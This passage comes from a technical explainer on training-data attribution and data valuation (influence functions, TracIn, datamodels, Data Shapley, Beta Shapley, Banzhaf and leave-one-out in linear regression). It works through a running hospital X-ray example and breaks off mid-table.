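Because θˢ is now an optimum, the earlier derivation still applies, with H replaced by G + λI. The Gauss-Newton matrix G keeps the curvature of the loss and drops the curvature of the network. Dropping the network's curvature is exact here because that term is multiplied by the slope of D, which is zero at θˢ. People were already using the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, G + λI, in place of the Hessian because it is always invertible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that this matrix is an approximation only for the original question, and is the correct one for the PBRF.

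Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the influence function's predicted changes in test loss with the changes under three procedures. The table gives rank correlations for five networks trained on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
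| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, each correlation is a rough estimate, and LeNet's 0.52 is not high. Still, the scores clearly correlate substantially with the PBRF and hardly at all with the results of retraining from the initial weights. In a two-layer language model trained for only ten passes over its data, stopping early caused the largest part of the mismatch.

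Linearising the PBRF gives exactly the influence formula, which makes the high correlations in the last column less surprising. They show that the linearisation and the matrix approximation introduce little error, but not whether the PBRF is the right quantity to estimate.

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is often the right quantity to measure, because people mostly want to find influential or mislabelled examples, and the effect of extra training is a nuisance that the PBRF removes. That seems fair for an engineer debugging a classifier, but it is less convincing for a patient who asks what the classifier would have predicted if the hospital had never used his X-ray.

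### Following one example through training

Unrolled differentiation goes back to the actual training run. It tracks how the weights at each step would have differed if z had counted for slightly less. Let rₜ be the rate at which the weights at step t change as we reduce z's weight in the loss. It starts at zero, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that it obeys a simple recursion,

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, r_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B}\, \delta_t \nabla L(z; \theta_t),$$

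where ηₜ is the learning rate, B the batch size, Hₜ the batch's average Hessian, and δₜ is 1 if z is in the batch and 0 otherwise. Whenever z comes up, the last term adds a kick. At every step, whether or not z comes up, the other examples push back and the factor (I − ηₜHₜ) usually shrinks what earlier kicks left behind. The estimated effect on the query is the query gradient at the end of training times the final r.

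Suppose the healing-time model trains with all ten patients in every batch, a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting value of θ = 6. For the slow healer, r goes from 0 to −0.45, −0.675, and −0.788, and eventually settles at −0.9. Multiplying this final r by the query gradient of 2 gives −1.8, the same value the influence function gives.

Once r has stopped changing on average, the kicks and the pushing back must cancel, and solving for r gives H⁻¹∇L(z)/n. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for training with random batches, without assuming that the loss is convex. Their proof mainly requires that the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule and that the weights settle quickly enough into some local minimum, which needn't be the only one. Then r converges to the influence function plus a component along directions where the loss has no curvature. If the weights settle at a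 saddle point instead, r diverges.

The theorem was checked on a small regression task, predicting the strength of concrete. The correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions had almost no effect on the measured quantities.

Influence functions can therefore be defended in two ways outside the convex case. The PBRF applies to a model that stopped training at any point, but it doesn't measure the effect of training on different data. The limit theorem does cover that effect, but only for a fixed random seed and after long training. For a model that stopped early, unrolled differentiation is more faithful because it doesn't assume convergence.

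Unrolled differentiation also takes more computation. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduces SOURCE, which reduces the computation by dividing the training run into segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each one. SOURCE did better than existing methods, especially on networks that had not converged or had gone through several stages of training. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) adds that SOURCE also assumes the segments' gradients and curvature are independent.

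The recursion above runs forward, so it takes one training example and gives its effect on any number of queries. To explain one prediction, we need the effect of every training example on one query. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore go through the recorded run backward. Their method, MAGIC, computes the derivative of the query's output with respect to the weight of every training example at once, without approximating the curvature.

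*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that computing this derivative, known as a metagradient, takes about as much computation as training the model. Adding up a metagradient's entries for any subset of the training data predicts the effect of removing that subset, and Ilyas and Engstrom found such predictions to be nearly perfect. The predictions are for a run with the same initial weights and data order. The calculation also needs training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights lead to proportionally small changes in the final model. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tests attribution along the training path while a model is acquiring a capability, and finds that the attribution's validity depends on the training recipe because of this smoothness requirement.

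### TracIn

TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, keeps a running account of what each example did during training. Suppose first that each step uses a single example. A step on z changes the weights by −η∇L(z), so to first order the query's loss falls by

$$\eta \, \nabla L(q; \theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z; \theta_t).$$

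If the loss gradients for a training example z and the query point the same way, a training step that lowers the loss on z also lowers the loss on the query. An idealized version of TracIn scores z by adding up the actual reductions in the query's loss over every step that used z. The scores of all training examples sum to the total reduction in the query's loss during training, a property similar to the efficiency axiom for Shapley values.

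Nobody wants to store the weights after every step, so the practical version adds the gradient products at a few saved checkpoints C, with batch size b:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \frac{1}{b} \sum_{t \in C} \eta_t \, \nabla L(q; \theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z; \theta_t).$$

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that this formula assumes training uses every example once between checkpoints. In practice people often use only the last checkpoint, so the score captures little of an example's influence over the course of training. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the formula describes plain gradient descent, which is a problem for the many models trained with optimisers that rescale each weight's step.

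TracIn needs no Hessian, which makes it simple to implement, and it works on models that are far from a minimum. But it doesn't estimate the leave-one-out effect, because it ignores how the other examples' updates would have changed if one example had been absent. In the healing-time model, at θ = 6 and with a learning rate of 0.5, the slow healer adds 0.5 × 2 × (−9)/10 = −0.9 to its TracIn score at every step. After ten steps the score is −9, although the model has not moved and deleting this patient changes the query's loss by only −1.5. The other nine patients' scores total +9, because their gradients cancelled the slow healer's at every step.

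For some purposes this is an advantage. TracIn gives credit to both copies of a duplicated X-ray, for instance, where leave-one-out may credit neither.

### Datamodels

Datamodels avoid derivatives altogether. Someone trains many models on random subsets of the training set, records each model's output on the query, and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset:

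$$\text{output}(q; S) \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \mathbf{1}[z_i \in S].$$

Each coefficient wᵢ is the score of one training example. If the output is the loss, we flip the sign, since a helpful example lowers the loss. Every query needs its own regression, but all the regressions can use the same trained models.

*Datamodels* (2022) tested the linear regression on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, using as the output the margin by which the model favours the correct class. For each of several subsets that the regression had not seen, the researchers trained 100 models, averaged their outputs, and compared the average with the linear prediction. The two matched almost perfectly, for individual queries as well as in aggregate, even though training a network is highly nonlinear.

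Because of the averaging, a datamodel describes what the training procedure tends to do, whereas TracIn and MAGIC describe one particular run.

The coefficients also differ from leave-one-out effects on the full training set, because the random subsets leave out other examples too. Suppose each example is in a subset with probability one half, and either of two duplicate X-rays is enough for the model to recognise a rare break. When the first copy is absent, the second is also absent half the time, so each copy gets half the credit. With enough subsets drawn this way, the coefficients are the examples' Banzhaf values.

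*DsDm* (2024), which uses datamodels to select training data, describes the regression as the optimal way to estimate the coefficients, but a compute-intensive one because it requires training a model for every subset. Faster estimators such as TRAK exist partly to reduce the number of training runs.

### What the scores say about a language model

Grosse and colleagues scaled influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They used the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, with further approximations to make it manageable at this size. In the large models, the most influential training passages were related to the output in meaning, not just through shared words.

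This is indirect evidence against the idea that large language models only stitch together passages with matching words. Grosse and colleagues present their scores as approximations to the PBRF, so a high score means that the finished model is sensitive to a passage, but it does not establish what a model trained without the passage would have written.

Adding up the scores of several passages introduces another error. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* notes that additive scores over-count near-duplicates, which are common in web text.

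All the methods above also hold the rest of the data fixed, but some of a language model's later training may use text that the model itself generated. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* constructs a small case in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the rewards. The effect of an early observation has opposite signs depending on whether the later data stay fixed or the learner collects them again, so a training example that seems to have helped might have done harm.

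### A counterfactual about data

An attribution score measures how the prediction would change if the training data were different. Even a perfectly accurate score doesn't show how the model computes the output from the input, which people often expect from an explanation. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* contrasts attribution with mechanistic approaches, which try to describe that computation.

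Influence scores can reveal that two models reach the same answer in different ways. Koh and Liang compared a network with a retrained last layer to a support vector machine that works from the distance between images. Both correctly classified the same picture of a fish. For the support vector machine, training images had less influence the further they were from the picture in pixel distance, and nearby fish mostly helped while nearby dogs mostly harmed. For the network, some of the most helpful training images were dogs that looked nothing like the fish. Identifying the internal features the network relied on would require looking inside it.

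Sometimes it is more useful to examine the data. In another of Koh and Liang's experiments, a logistic regression predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, using 127 features and about 20,000 training records. The records originally included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not, leaving 4 children, 3 of them readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

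The problem was hard to see from the model's weights, since 14 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang picked a misclassified child at random and scored the training records, the scores of the four children were 30 to 40 times as large in magnitude as that of the next most influential record. The three who had been readmitted had strongly negative scores, and the fourth had a strongly positive one. Koh and Liang then differentiated with respect to the features of those four records and found that the child marker contributed much of the effect.

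They had planted this error, so they knew what to look for, and influence functions work best on logistic regression. For a model of that kind, though, the scores gave a doctor a short list of records to check and a good reason to collect more data on children.

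## Scoring training examples for accuracy on a whole dataset

To score training examples by their effect on a model's overall accuracy, we need to measure how good any possible training set is. We use the utility V(S), which is the performance on a validation set of a model trained only on the subset S of the training data. Performance is usually accuracy, but it can be any measure where higher is better, such as negative mean loss. If D is the full training set, V(D) is the performance of the model trained on all the data, and V(∅) is the performance of a model with no training data, which can only guess.

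Most methods that use V(S) add an example z to various subsets of the other examples, record the gain V(S ∪ {z}) − V(S) each time, and average the gains. Deng and colleagues call these methods weighted marginal contributions because they differ in how much weight they give each subset. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the subset that contains every example except z.

### Three copies of one X-ray

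Suppose a training set contains three identical X-rays of a broken wrist. Validation accuracy is 0.5 if the model trains on none of them and 0.9 if it trains on one or more, regardless of which other examples it trains on.

Leave-one-out gives each of the three copies a score of zero because deleting one leaves the other two, even though deleting all three would lower accuracy by 40 percentage points.

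Under the Shapley value, the first copy in each order adds 0.4 and the later ones add nothing. Each copy comes first in a third of the orders, so each scores 0.4/3, or about 0.133, and the three scores add up to 0.4.

The Banzhaf value averages over subsets instead of orders. The other two copies have four equally weighted subsets: neither copy, only the first, only the second, and both. The copy we are scoring adds 0.4 to the empty subset and nothing to the other three, so each copy scores 0.4/4 = 0.1, and the three scores add up to 0.3.

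With more copies, the two methods give different results. Ten copies would each get a Shapley value of 0.04, which still adds up to 0.4. Each would get a Banzhaf value of only 0.4/512, or about 0.0008, which adds up to 0.008. So the Banzhaf value still gives credit to a few duplicates, but it gives almost none to a large cluster of them, much as leave-one-out does.

### Estimating Data Shapley

The exact Shapley value requires a trained model for every subset. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, the preprint of *Data Shapley*, estimate it from a random sample of orders. If π is a random order and P(z) is the set of examples that come before z in it, then

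$$\phi(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[ V(P(z) \cup \{z\}) - V(P(z)) \big].$$

The procedure, called permutation sampling, has four steps:

1. Shuffle the training examples.
2. Train a model on the first example, then on the first two, then on the first three, and so on, measuring V each time.
3. Credit each example with the change in V when it joined.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, averaging each example's credits, until the averages settle.

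Late in a shuffle, the model has already trained on most of the data, and one more example makes almost no difference. Ghorbani and Zou therefore stop early. They resample the test set to estimate how much V varies by chance, and once V is within that margin of V(D), they give every remaining example in the shuffle zero credit. On synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 examples, the truncated scores had a correlation of between 0.984 and 0.995 with the exact values. On larger datasets, training on only the first quarter of each shuffle gave scores with a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the untruncated ones.

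Their other shortcut, Gradient Shapley, starts one model from random weights and takes a single gradient step on each example in turn, instead of training a new model for each position in the shuffle. It credits each example with the change in V after its step, so one pass through the data scores every example. Ghorbani and Zou found that, on synthetic datasets of 1,000 examples, these scores had correlations with those from the truncated method of 0.94 to 0.97 for logistic regression and 0.80 to 0.88 for a neural network. The correlations were lower in the experiments with wrong labels, at 0.62 for clothing images and 0.57 for flower images. Covert and Lee add that the order of the steps affects the result, which is undesirable in a score that should depend only on which examples are in the set.

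### Removing low-value and high-value data

The most direct test of a value is to remove examples and retrain. Ghorbani and Zou did this with records from UK Biobank, a large British health database. They used 1,000 patients to predict later diagnoses of breast cancer and another 1,000 for skin cancer. Half of the patients in each set had the diagnosis, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Logistic regression on 285 features was right 68.7% of the time for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer.

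Removing the patients with the highest values first lowered accuracy, while removing those with the lowest values first raised it. The researchers measured accuracy on patients they had not used to compute the values, so the improvement was not just a result of fitting the validation set.

The values were also used to choose new patients. A random forest was trained to predict a patient's value from the features and diagnosis, and then ranked 2,000 candidates from highest to lowest predicted value. Adding candidates in that order raised accuracy faster than adding them at random or by leave-one-out score.

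The paper's largest gains came from a task where the training data poorly matched the data of interest. Ghorbani and Zou collected 1,155 pictures of seven kinds of skin lesion from a web image search and computed each picture's value, measuring V on 400 images that experts had taken and labelled. They then deleted the pictures with negative values, weighted the rest in proportion to their values, and retrained the last layer of a pretrained network. Accuracy on 400 other expert images rose from 29.6% to 37.8%. Because they deleted and reweighted together, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the deletions. The comparison also doesn't show whether adding the first 400 expert images to the training set would have worked better.

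To test how well each method finds wrong labels, Ghorbani and Zou flipped 600 of 3,000 labels in a spam dataset and mislabelled 100 of 1,000 images in each of two image datasets, then inspected examples from the lowest value upward. Data Shapley needed the fewest inspections in all three cases, though its advantage over leave-one-out depended on the model. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for logistic regression on flower images but was about as good as random inspection for the naive Bayes spam filter and a small convolutional network.

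A low value can also reveal a problem in how someone collected the data. When Ghorbani and Zou scored 22 health centres instead of single patients, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the whole population, but in Nottingham the patients with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age. The researchers suggest that this unusual population explains the negative value, but they did not test this by changing the data.

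### Weighting subsets by size

Data Shapley gives equal weight to every subset size. It averages the gains from adding an example to subsets of each size, starting with the empty set, and then averages those averages. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, argue that this includes too much noise. Adding an example to a large set barely changes V, so chance variation can hide the effect.

One experiment used 200 training examples, a tenth of them with flipped labels. Adding a correctly labelled example to a small subset improved accuracy clearly more than adding a mislabelled one. For subsets of more than about 150 examples, the experiment found no reliable difference on any of the four datasets.

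Their method, Beta Shapley, can give more weight to small subsets. One way to describe it is to pick a probability t between 0 and 1, include each of the other examples with probability t, and measure the gain from adding z to the resulting subset S_t. Averaging over t gives

$$\phi(z) = \int_0^1 p(t)\; \mathbb{E}\big[ V(S_t \cup \{z\}) - V(S_t) \big]\, dt .$$

Beta(α, β)-Shapley uses a density p(t) proportional to t^(β−1)(1 − t)^(α−1). When α is large, t is usually small, so most subsets are small, while a large β makes most of them large. With α = β = 1, every t is equally likely and the result is Data Shapley.

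Fixing t at one half instead gives Data Banzhaf, which Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, define as

$$\phi(z) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{z\}} \big[ V(S \cup \{z\}) - V(S) \big].$$

The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight. Because far more subsets contain about half of the examples than very few or nearly all of them, sizes near half get most of the total weight. With 1,000 training examples, almost all of it falls on subsets of between 450 and 550 examples. The Banzhaf value also equals the average V of the subsets that contain z minus the average V of those that don't.

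In the three-copies example, a copy adds 0.4 only if both other copies are absent, which has probability (1 − t)². Averaging 0.4(1 − t)² over t gives the scores in the table below. The last two columns give Kwon and Zou's results for logistic regression, averaged over 15 datasets. The F1 score measures how well each method found flipped labels, where 1 means it found all of them and flagged nothing else. The accuracy is for a model trained on a quarter of the data, with higher-valued examples more likely to be chosen.

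| Method | Average share of the other examples present | Score of each of three copies | F1 for flipped labels | Accuracy with 25% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(16, 1) | 6% | 0.356 | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 20% | 0.267 | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Data Shapley | 50% | 0.133 | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Data Banzhaf | 50% | 0.100 | – | – |
| Beta(1, 4) | 80% | 0.027 | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Leave-one-out | 100% | 0 | 0.178 | 0.564 |

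Choosing the quarter at random gave an accuracy of 0.722. Data Shapley scored 2.7 percentage points higher, and shifting the weight to small subsets added another 0.8. Leave-one-out did much worse than random choice. Data Shapley's label results are less impressive than they look, because a method that flags labels the model is unsure about, without trying to value data, reached an F1 of 0.42.

Small subsets aren't best for every task. When Kwon and Zou removed the lowest-valued examples one by one from the full dataset, Data Shapley did slightly better than the other methods. They suggest this is because the removals start from a large set, so gains in large subsets matter. Beta(16, 1) scores would also be unsuitable for dividing a payment, because the scores of the three copies add up to 1.07, although the copies together raise accuracy by only 0.4.

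Wang and Jia proposed Data Banzhaf mainly because its rankings change little with random variation in V, and they tested it with neural networks on 13 datasets. When they trained on examples in proportion to their values, Data Banzhaf gave the best accuracy, or tied for best, on 11 datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 64.2% with Data Banzhaf, 63.5% with Data Shapley and 60.9% with uniform weights. The evidence that Data Banzhaf is best at finding flipped labels is weaker. It had the highest F1 on 6 of the 13 datasets, but its mean F1 was 0.33, compared with 0.35 for Data Shapley, although Wang and Jia describe it as best overall.

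### Why the top-valued examples can make a poor training set

As with the grip-strength columns, keeping the highest-scoring training examples doesn't always give the best subset. Some researchers have found that Data Shapley gives large gains over random selection, and others have found none. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, explain why with a small example, which we can adapt to hospitals.

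Suppose the validation X-rays come in equal numbers from three types of scanner, A, B and C, and a model reads an X-ray correctly only if it has trained on images from the same type of scanner. In one scenario, hospital 1 has images from A, hospital 2 has images from B, and hospital 3 has images from C. In another, hospitals 1 and 2 each have images from both A and B, and hospital 3 has images from C.

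| Training data from | Accuracy if each hospital has one scanner type | Accuracy if hospitals 1 and 2 have the same two types |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Hospital 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Hospital 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Hospitals 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Hospitals 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Hospitals 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every hospital has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both scenarios. A buyer who can afford data from two hospitals could choose any pair in the first scenario, but in the second the pair must include hospital 3. The buyer can't tell from the Shapley values which scenario is real.

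A set of n examples has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, each with its own utility V, and the Shapley values summarize them in only n numbers. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that for any list of scores and any two different subsets, there are two utility functions that both produce those scores but rank the two subsets in opposite orders. So no rule that compares two subsets using only Shapley values can guarantee better results than guessing. The same holds for leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

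That result covers the worst case over all possible utility functions, and real ones have more structure. Wang, Yang and colleagues also prove that Data Shapley picks the best subset from a mix of good and bad examples if two conditions hold: swapping a bad example for a good one never lowers V, and the budget equals the number of good examples. This helps explain why Data Shapley does well at finding wrong labels but is less reliable for choosing among examples that are all sound. More generally, it picks the best subset when each example has a fixed quality score and V(S) always rises with the sum of the scores in S. Duplicates break this condition because a second copy adds to the sum but not to V.

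They suggest fitting a function of this kind to V before relying on the values. In their experiments, selecting data by Data Shapley worked better when the function fit V more closely.

### Signals from a single training run

Some scores measure how well the model does on each training example during one ordinary training run, so they require neither retraining nor a query. Covert and Lee's lecture describes two of these.

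Toneva and colleagues introduced forgetting events in 2019. Each time an example appears in a batch, the training program checks whether the model classifies it correctly. A forgetting event occurs when the model misclassifies an example it classified correctly earlier. Some examples are never forgotten once learned, and Toneva and colleagues found that these "unforgettable" examples are simpler and more typical of their class. Covert and Lee report that removing them did not hurt the model's performance.

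Pleiss and colleagues introduced the area under the margin in 2020 to find wrong labels. The logit z_c is the model's raw score for class c. For an example x with label y, the margin in epoch t (one pass through the training data) is the logit for the labelled class minus the largest logit for any other class, and the score is the average over T epochs:

$$\text{AUM}(x, y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{c \neq y} z_c^{(t)}(x) \Big).$$

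An X-ray of a broken wrist might be mislabelled "no fracture". Early in training, the other broken wrists push the model towards "fracture", so the margin is negative. Later the model may memorise the wrong label. If the margins over four epochs are −2.0, −1.5, −0.4 and 0.5, the final model predicts "no fracture", but the average margin is still −0.85. The average therefore helps reveal an error that checking only the final model would miss.

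Pleiss and colleagues added deliberately mislabelled examples and used those examples' scores as a guide to how low a score has to be before an example looks mislabelled. Deleting the suspicious examples improved performance on datasets with crowdsourced labels.

Neither score estimates how validation accuracy would change if an example were absent. V(S) doesn't appear in either definition, so switching to a different validation set would leave both scores unchanged, even if the examples that helped accuracy on the old set hurt it on the new one. Both scores also come from a training run that included the example.

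Two examples with the same forgetting count can have opposite effects on accuracy. An X-ray that the model keeps forgetting may have the wrong label, in which case removing it would probably help, or it may show a subtle break that the model needs to learn. An X-ray that the model never forgets may be one of a thousand similar ones, or it may be the only picture of a rare break, which the model memorised early. The evidence that the unforgettable examples in Toneva and colleagues' datasets were mostly redundant as a group comes from retraining without them, rather than from the forgetting counts.

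### Selecting training text for language models

People who train language models have far more web text than they want to use, so they could in principle use attribution to choose which text to train on. The target function then measures the model's behaviour over a whole set of prompts or test questions.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Coalson and colleagues tried to make a model less toxic. The model, Pythia-160M, has 160 million weights and was trained on a billion tokens of web text. They used influence functions to score each document by how much it contributed to toxic continuations of a standard set of prompts, then retrained the model without the highest-scoring ones.

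Deleting whole documents worked badly. Removing the top 10% reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced toxicity by 33%, but it also worsened the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) by 21% and its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, by 13%.

The document scores combined several things, including common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues therefore scored single tokens, subtracted the influence on non-toxic text, and looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens. They penalised about 2% of the tokens during training instead of deleting documents. This reduced toxicity on new prompts by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion weights and kept fluency within the limits they had set. The tokens chosen with the small model also worked for the larger ones, so one attribution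 run on a small model may be enough.

This effect is large, and it came from actually changing the training. But all the models trained on the same collection of text. Matlin and colleagues point out that the study doesn't show whether the approach would work on new text, or whether it would beat a toxic-token classifier that needs little computation, once we count the computation spent on influence scores.

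The evidence on how to select text to improve general ability is mixed. Matlin and colleagues cite studies of models with 125 million to 1.7 billion weights in which choosing web text by its similarity to a reference collection did not beat random selection or datamodels. They say attribution-based selection methods have produced both gains and losses. In runs with up to 9 billion weights and a limited supply of text, unfiltered text began to give better results than filtered text once training had to repeat the filtered text too many times.

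Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments in their own paper. They argue that researchers should use attribution to find properties of useful text, turn those properties into a selection rule, and test the rule on new text against simpler selectors. Both approaches should use the same total amount of computation, including what attribution requires. They say their position fails if attribution-based rules don't win that comparison. This seems like the right test, because a selector that saves training time is of little use if finding it takes more time than it saves.

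An example's past influence may also be a poor guide to its future usefulness. A document that helped a model learn basic grammar may add nothing once the model knows grammar, and a physics text may become useful only after the model has learned some mathematics. Matlin and colleagues therefore define the value of a change to the data relative to the current checkpoint, the rest of the data mixture and the remaining training budget.

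### What a value depends on

Critics often object that data values describe the whole training set-up more than the data. The value of an X-ray, for example, depends on the validation set, the learning algorithm and the other X-rays in the training set.

Ghorbani and Zou's experiments show how much the validation set matters. They valued face photographs used to train a gender classifier. The training set was 21% female and 5% Black, and they measured V on a set balanced by sex and skin colour. All the photographs with negative values were of men, and the most valuable 20% were of women. After they deleted and reweighted photographs, accuracy on the balanced set rose from 84.1% to 91.5%. With a mostly male validation set, the ranking could have been quite different.

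In another experiment, Ghorbani and Zou valued 146 demographic groups in a hospital readmissions dataset without balancing the validation set in this way. Racial minorities received lower values, which may partly reflect the size of the groups. The difference would matter a great deal if someone used the values to pay patients. Ghorbani and Zou don't recommend paying people exactly according to their scores.

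The rankings also depend on the choice of model. The researchers ranked the 22 health centres by value for predicting each of ten cancers, using three different models. The average rank correlation was 0.52 between logistic regression and a random forest, 0.42 between the random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, and 0.32 between logistic regression and the nearest-neighbour classifier. For one cancer, the correlation was −0.17.

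Ghorbani and Zou regard this dependence as reasonable and even desirable, since data that help a flexible model can mislead a simple one. Their view works for an engineer who has already chosen a model and a task, but it doesn't help someone who wants to price data before knowing who will buy them.

*A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* addresses the part of the objection that concerns the other data. A seller might compute a high value for an X-ray within the seller's own dataset, but the buyer's dataset is different and nothing guarantees that the value carries over. The paper's remedy, averaging over training sets drawn from a population 𝒫, gives the distributional Shapley value, which has a simple equivalent form,

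$$\nu(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[ V(S \cup \{z\}) - V(S) \big],$$

where we pick a size k between 1 and m at random and draw the k − 1 examples in S from 𝒫. Here m is the size of dataset we have in mind. Unlike an ordinary Shapley value, ν(z) exists for an X-ray that isn't in anyone's training set yet.

When the task is to estimate the mean of a population, the paper derives an example's value exactly. An example has an above-average value if it lies closer to the true mean than a typical example. For the hospital that predicts one healing time for everybody, a patient who took 15 weeks to heal would have a low value regardless of the hospital's other patients.

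The paper also proves that these values are stable if V is. Suppose replacing one training example with another changes V by at most a constant times the distance between them, where the constant depends on the size of the training set. Then similar examples have similar values, and a small shift in the population changes the values only slightly. The paper proves the condition for a class of regularised kernel methods, so the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to deep networks. In a pricing case study, a broker listed distributional values as prices, and the simulated buyers received about as much value as the broker had claimed. More recent research, cited in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026), derives confidence intervals for Data Shapley values when the population changes.

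Averaging over datasets removes the dependence on one collection, but the value still depends on the population, the size m, the learning algorithm and the validation set. The average can also differ from the value to a particular buyer. A broker may correctly list a high price for an X-ray of a rare break because most hospitals don't have one like it, but a hospital that already has two copies would gain nothing from a third.

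## Why the local and global rankings differ

In linear regression, a formula gives the exact effect of deleting a training example, and training doesn't depend on a random seed. If the local and global rankings differ even here, it must be because they measure different things, not because of estimation error.

Suppose a hospital predicts how long a broken wrist will take to heal from how swollen it is. Let x be a patient's swelling and y the healing time in weeks, both relative to a typical patient, so negative values mean less swelling or faster healing. Patients 1 to 5 in the training set have (x, y) equal to (−2, −1), (−1, −2), (0, −1), (1, 2) and (2, 2). The least-squares line fitted to these points is y = x.

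### Leverage and the leave-one-out shortcut

Let X be the matrix with a row (1, xᵢ) for each training patient, and let **y** be the column of healing times. The line's predictions for the training patients are

$$\hat{\mathbf y} = P\,\mathbf y, \qquad P = X (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top .$$

Statisticians call P the hat matrix because it puts the hat on y. Its entry hᵢⱼ is the amount by which the prediction for patient i rises if we add one week to patient j's healing time and refit the line. The diagonal entries hᵢᵢ are the leverage scores, which lie between 0 and 1 and which Covert and Lee describe as self-influence. We can define the same quantity for a query with swelling q, and for these five patients it works out as

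$$h(q, i) = 0.2 + 0.1\, q\, x_i .$$

Patients 1 and 5, at the two ends, therefore have a leverage of 0.6. Patients 2 and 4 have 0.3, and patient 3, in the middle, has 0.2. Leverage depends only on the swelling, so a wrong healing time doesn't change it.

To find the effect of deleting patient i, suppose we delete the patient and refit, and the new line predicts a healing time of ŷ₋ᵢ(xᵢ) for him. If we now put him back with exactly that healing time, the line doesn't move, because the point already lies on it. Deleting patient i is therefore equivalent to lowering his healing time by rᵢ = yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ(xᵢ), which lowers the prediction for the query by h(q, i)rᵢ. Let eᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ be his residual, the error of the original line. Applying the same argument to patient i's own prediction gives rᵢ = eᵢ + hᵢᵢrᵢ, so rᵢ = eᵢ/(1 − hᵢᵢ), and

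$$\hat y_{-i}(q) - \hat y(q) = -\,\frac{h(q,i)\; e_i}{1 - h_{ii}} .$$

Cook's distance measures how far the deletion moves all the training predictions together:

$$D_i = \frac{\sum_j \big(\hat y_j - \hat y_{-i}(x_j)\big)^2}{d\, s^2} = \frac{e_i^2}{d\, s^2} \cdot \frac{h_{ii}}{(1-h_{ii})^2} .$$

Here d is the number of coefficients (2 for a line), and s², the sum of squared residuals divided by n − d, is 4/3. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the same name for the change in the weights themselves.

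### Five patients, several rankings

| Patient | (x, y) | Residual | Leverage | Cook's distance | Change in the prediction at x = 2 after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−2, −1) | 1 | 0.6 | 1.41 | +0.5 |
| 2 | (−1, −2) | −1 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | −1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | +0.25 |
| 4 | (1, 2) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.23 | −0.571 |
| 5 | (2, 2) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Patient 1 has by far the largest Cook's distance. Removing him changes the fitted line from y = x to y = 1.5x − 0.5, which moves the prediction at x = −2 by a week and a half. But the lines cross at x = 1, so removing him doesn't change the prediction there, and at x = 2 patient 4 affects the prediction slightly more than he does.

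Cook's distance is global because it covers every training patient, but it measures how far predictions move, not how accurate they are. To measure accuracy, we need validation patients whose healing times we know. We use patient A at (2, 3) and patient B at (−2, −2.5). The original line has squared errors of 1 and 0.25 for them, a mean of 0.625. The next table shows how much each deletion changes these errors. A positive change means the error rose, so the deleted patient was helping accuracy.

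| Deleted patient | Change for A | Change for B | Mean change | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | +0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.898 | +0.449 | 0.449 |
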